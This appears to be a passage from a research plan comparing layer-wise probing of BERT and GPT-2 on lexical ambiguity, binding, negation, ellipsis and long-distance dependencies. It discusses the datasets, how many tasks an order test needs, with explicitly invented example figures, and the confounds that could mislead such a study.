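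The third task uses RAW-C, a set of 672 sentence pairs, six for each ambiguous word, with human ratings of how closely the two uses are related. The word that settles the meaning comes before ambiguous nouns ("marinated lamb", "friendly lamb") and after ambiguous verbs ("broke the promise"). In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) left out the verbs when they studied the left-to-right Pythia models. They also wrote sentences that put the deciding word first, such as "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken".

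For a comparison of BERT and GPT-2, the verbs are the most useful part. The probe should read three tokens:

- "broke" in "She broke the promise", where GPT-2 can't do better than chance if the words before it are the same for both meanings, but BERT can
- "broke" in a second copy of that sentence, where both models have the information
- "broken" in "The promise was broken", where both have it without repetition

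Reading the state of "promise" would prove little, since the probe could succeed just by recognising that word. A similar problem affects "broken", because its state might contain "promise" without the model having combined the two. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) suggests measuring, as a control, how much the state just before the ambiguous word already predicts. In its six models, the preceding context accounted for only 8% to 21% of the effect under study at the deepest layer. The probe should also be tested on words that weren't in its training data, because it may have memorised the senses of those that were.

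RAW-C is small, so a larger part-of-speech test would help. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) tested GPT-2 on words that can be nouns or verbs, with the cue either before or after the word. In "these metal rings" (noun) and "this metal rings" (verb), for example, the cue comes before. GPT-2's continuations followed the later cues well but were less responsive to whether the determiner was singular or plural, particularly when it pointed to a verb. If a probe fails on "this metal rings", the reason could therefore be that GPT-2 makes little use of "this", regardless of which layer the probe reads.

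Probing ambiguous words might well refute the place claim. According to research summarised in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, information about word meaning peaks around layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama-2, while later layers are usually more informative in bidirectional models. But those results come from different models and methods. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* leaves training a probe on each layer of its left-to-right models to future work.

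### Binding, negation, ellipsis and long distances

Graichen and colleagues found little research on phenomena where syntax and meaning interact, and lower scores on most of them. The fourth group covers four of these:

- binding, the rules for which noun a word like "herself" can refer to
- negation, including polarity items such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a similar context
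- ellipsis, where the speaker leaves out words that the listener can fill in
- long-distance dependencies, such as a question word at the front that belongs with a verb much later

BLiMP includes all four in English. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) adds PoSH-Bench, with 500 manually checked pairs per subcategory and equal numbers of masculine and feminine reflexives. For other languages, *RuBLiMP* (2024) describes SLING, a Mandarin set with binding and polarity items, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes JBLiMP, a Japanese set that includes ellipsis. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) has 12,866 polarity-item pairs in 33 languages, and *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) has more than 128,000 subject-verb agreement pairs in 101 languages.

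The two polarity items in the table come from Güven and colleagues. The others are illustrations.

| Phenomenon | Dataset | Item | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | PoSH-Bench, SLING | The mother of the girl praised herself. | at "herself", whether it refers to "mother" or "girl" |
| Negation, English | BLiMPPI | She does not drink milk anymore. | at "anymore", whether a negation applies to it |
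| Negation, Turkish | BLiMPPI | Hiç kimse gelmedi. ("Nobody came.") | at the verb "gelmedi", whether it is negated |
| Ellipsis | BLiMP, JBLiMP | At the library Ann read one book and Tom read several. | at "several", whether the missing noun is "book" or "library" |
| Long distance | BLiMP | Which letter did the nurse say the doctor wrote? | at "wrote", whether its object came earlier |

These datasets pair grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. For GPT-2, it's better to probe for the relation that makes a sentence grammatical than for whether the sentence is grammatical, because the results for agreement errors suggested that GPT-2 may not need to encode errors. The experimenter can derive labels for the relation from the templates behind BLiMP and PoSH-Bench, or from the parsed corpora behind the two multilingual sets. According to *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural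 language models* (2026), 40 of BLiMP's 67 sets also have annotations marking the word where the two sentences diverge.

The right token to probe depends on the language. In Turkish, negation is part of the verb, which comes after "hiç kimse", so a left-to-right model's state at "hiç kimse" can't contain it. Many languages in MultiBLiMP allow the verb to come before its subject. When it does, the model's state at the verb can't contain the subject's number, so the probe has to read the state at the subject instead.

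BERT-base and GPT-2 small were trained mainly on English, so tests in these languages need other models. One option is to compare a BERT trained on Turkish or German with the Goldfish model for the same language, which belongs to a family of small left-to-right models for individual languages. Because the two models would have different training text, the comparison could support the presence and order claims in another language but couldn't show what caused any difference in results.

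The datasets also have weaknesses. BLiMPPI has 4,199 pairs for Russian but only 212 for English and six for Indonesian. Güven and colleagues asked people to check samples in 17 languages, and 9.6% of the judgements overall, and 30% of those for English, were that the pair lacked the intended contrast. The team then corrected or removed the faulty pairs. A simple model of five-word sequences also chose the right sentence in 62% of the English pairs and 90% of the Finnish ones, so it makes sense to report separate results for the pairs it gets wrong.

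Test difficulty is another problem. Small Goldfish models average 95.8% on MultiBLiMP's European languages, which leaves little room for differences. On JBLiMP's long-distance items, scores fell as low as 17%, where guessing would give 50%. BLiMP's ellipsis items cover only missing nouns, and Graichen and colleagues note that its violations may be easy to detect. Testing ellipsis of a whole verb phrase, as in "Ann left early and Tom did too", would need new sentences.

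### How many tasks the order test needs

Suppose the experimenter measures five tasks and gets these centres of gravity as relative depths. All the figures are invented.

| Task | BERT | Rank in BERT | GPT-2 | Rank in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.30 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Constituents | 0.41 | 2 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Dependencies | 0.45 | 3 | 0.36 | 2 |
| Semantic roles | 0.52 | 4 | 0.47 | 4 |
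| Coreference | 0.64 | 5 | 0.58 | 5 |

Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings. With n tasks and a difference d between a task's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9

This apparently strong agreement misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. There are only 120 ways to order five tasks, and five of them agree with BERT's order at least this well: the identical order and the four that swap two neighbours. Another five are equally close to the reverse order. If GPT-2's order had nothing to do with BERT's, the probability of a correlation this strong in either direction would therefore be 10/120, or about 0.083. The only swap was between two syntactic tasks whose depths in GPT-2 differ by a quarter of a layer.

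| Number of tasks | Correlation after one swap of neighbours | Its exact two-sided p-value | Lowest correlation with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.083 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.00000005 | 0.59 |

With eight tasks, the correlation can be significant even if a few tasks swap places, and with twelve, even if the orders differ considerably. A significant correlation only rules out unrelated orders. One very early task and one very late one can produce much of the correlation, even if the tasks between them are scrambled.

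A more direct test is to calculate the probability that all the syntactic tasks would come before all the semantic ones by chance. With three syntactic and two semantic tasks, it is 1 in 10, so even a perfect result is weak evidence. The probability falls to 1 in 56 for the full edge-probing suite, which has three syntactic and five semantic tasks, and to 1 in 924 with six of each. Because a single exception would rule out a perfect separation, the experimenter should also count how many syntactic-semantic pairs come in the expected order.

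These calculations treat the tasks as independent. Suppose instead that twelve tasks fall into four families of three, and the tasks in each family always move together because they depend on the same information. Then only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders are possible, and even a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, the same as with four independent tasks. Real tasks will fall somewhere between this case and full independence. For instance, subject number and object number are closely related, while binding and part of speech have less in common.

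More tasks are easy to find. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes FlashHolmes, which has nearly 200 ready-made probing datasets for 66 linguistic tasks. Many of these tasks are closely related, so the experimenter should choose tasks from different families and shuffle whole families when calculating the p-value. Using more random seeds makes each centre of gravity more precise but doesn't increase the number of tasks.

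BERT's order isn't perfectly stable, which also limits how high the correlation can be. If two halves of the test data give BERT orders that correlate at only 0.8, GPT-2's order is unlikely to correlate more strongly with BERT's.

### How the study could mislead

Several of these problems make GPT-2 look less like BERT than it is, so a match between the two models would often be more convincing than a mismatch. Shortcuts are the main exception, since the models' results can match just because the test sentences are easy.

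A dataset that always puts the decisive cue at the start could favour BERT over GPT-2. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) examined texts with several words that reveal a person's gender. It found that fine-tuned BERT depended most on the first of these words, while fine-tuned GPT-2 usually depended more on later ones.

Small datasets can also overstate how well models perform. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) expanded two popular test sets to 750 sentence pairs each, from 18 pairs for negation and 44 for reversed roles. The scores of the 22 models tested dropped by 20% to 57%.

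| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 lacks the words that decide the label | BERT drops to GPT-2's level when it loses the same words |
| The probe learns the task by itself | it does almost as well on random labels or on a model with random weights |
| The probe trains badly on GPT-2's states | the profile changes after standardisation, or a larger probe does worse than a linear one |
| Span length determines the order | tasks change places from one range of lengths to another |
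| Cue position favours one model | the gap changes when the cues move |
| The test sentences contain a shortcut | a word list or a model of five-word sequences also succeeds |
| The test set is too small or has faulty pairs | two halves of the data disagree, or native speakers reject the labels |
| BERT knows the test passages from Wikipedia | its lead shrinks on recent text from elsewhere |
| The result depends on one measure | the best layer and the centre of gravity lead to different conclusions |
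| The model doesn't use the property | removing it from the states changes the output no more than removing random directions |
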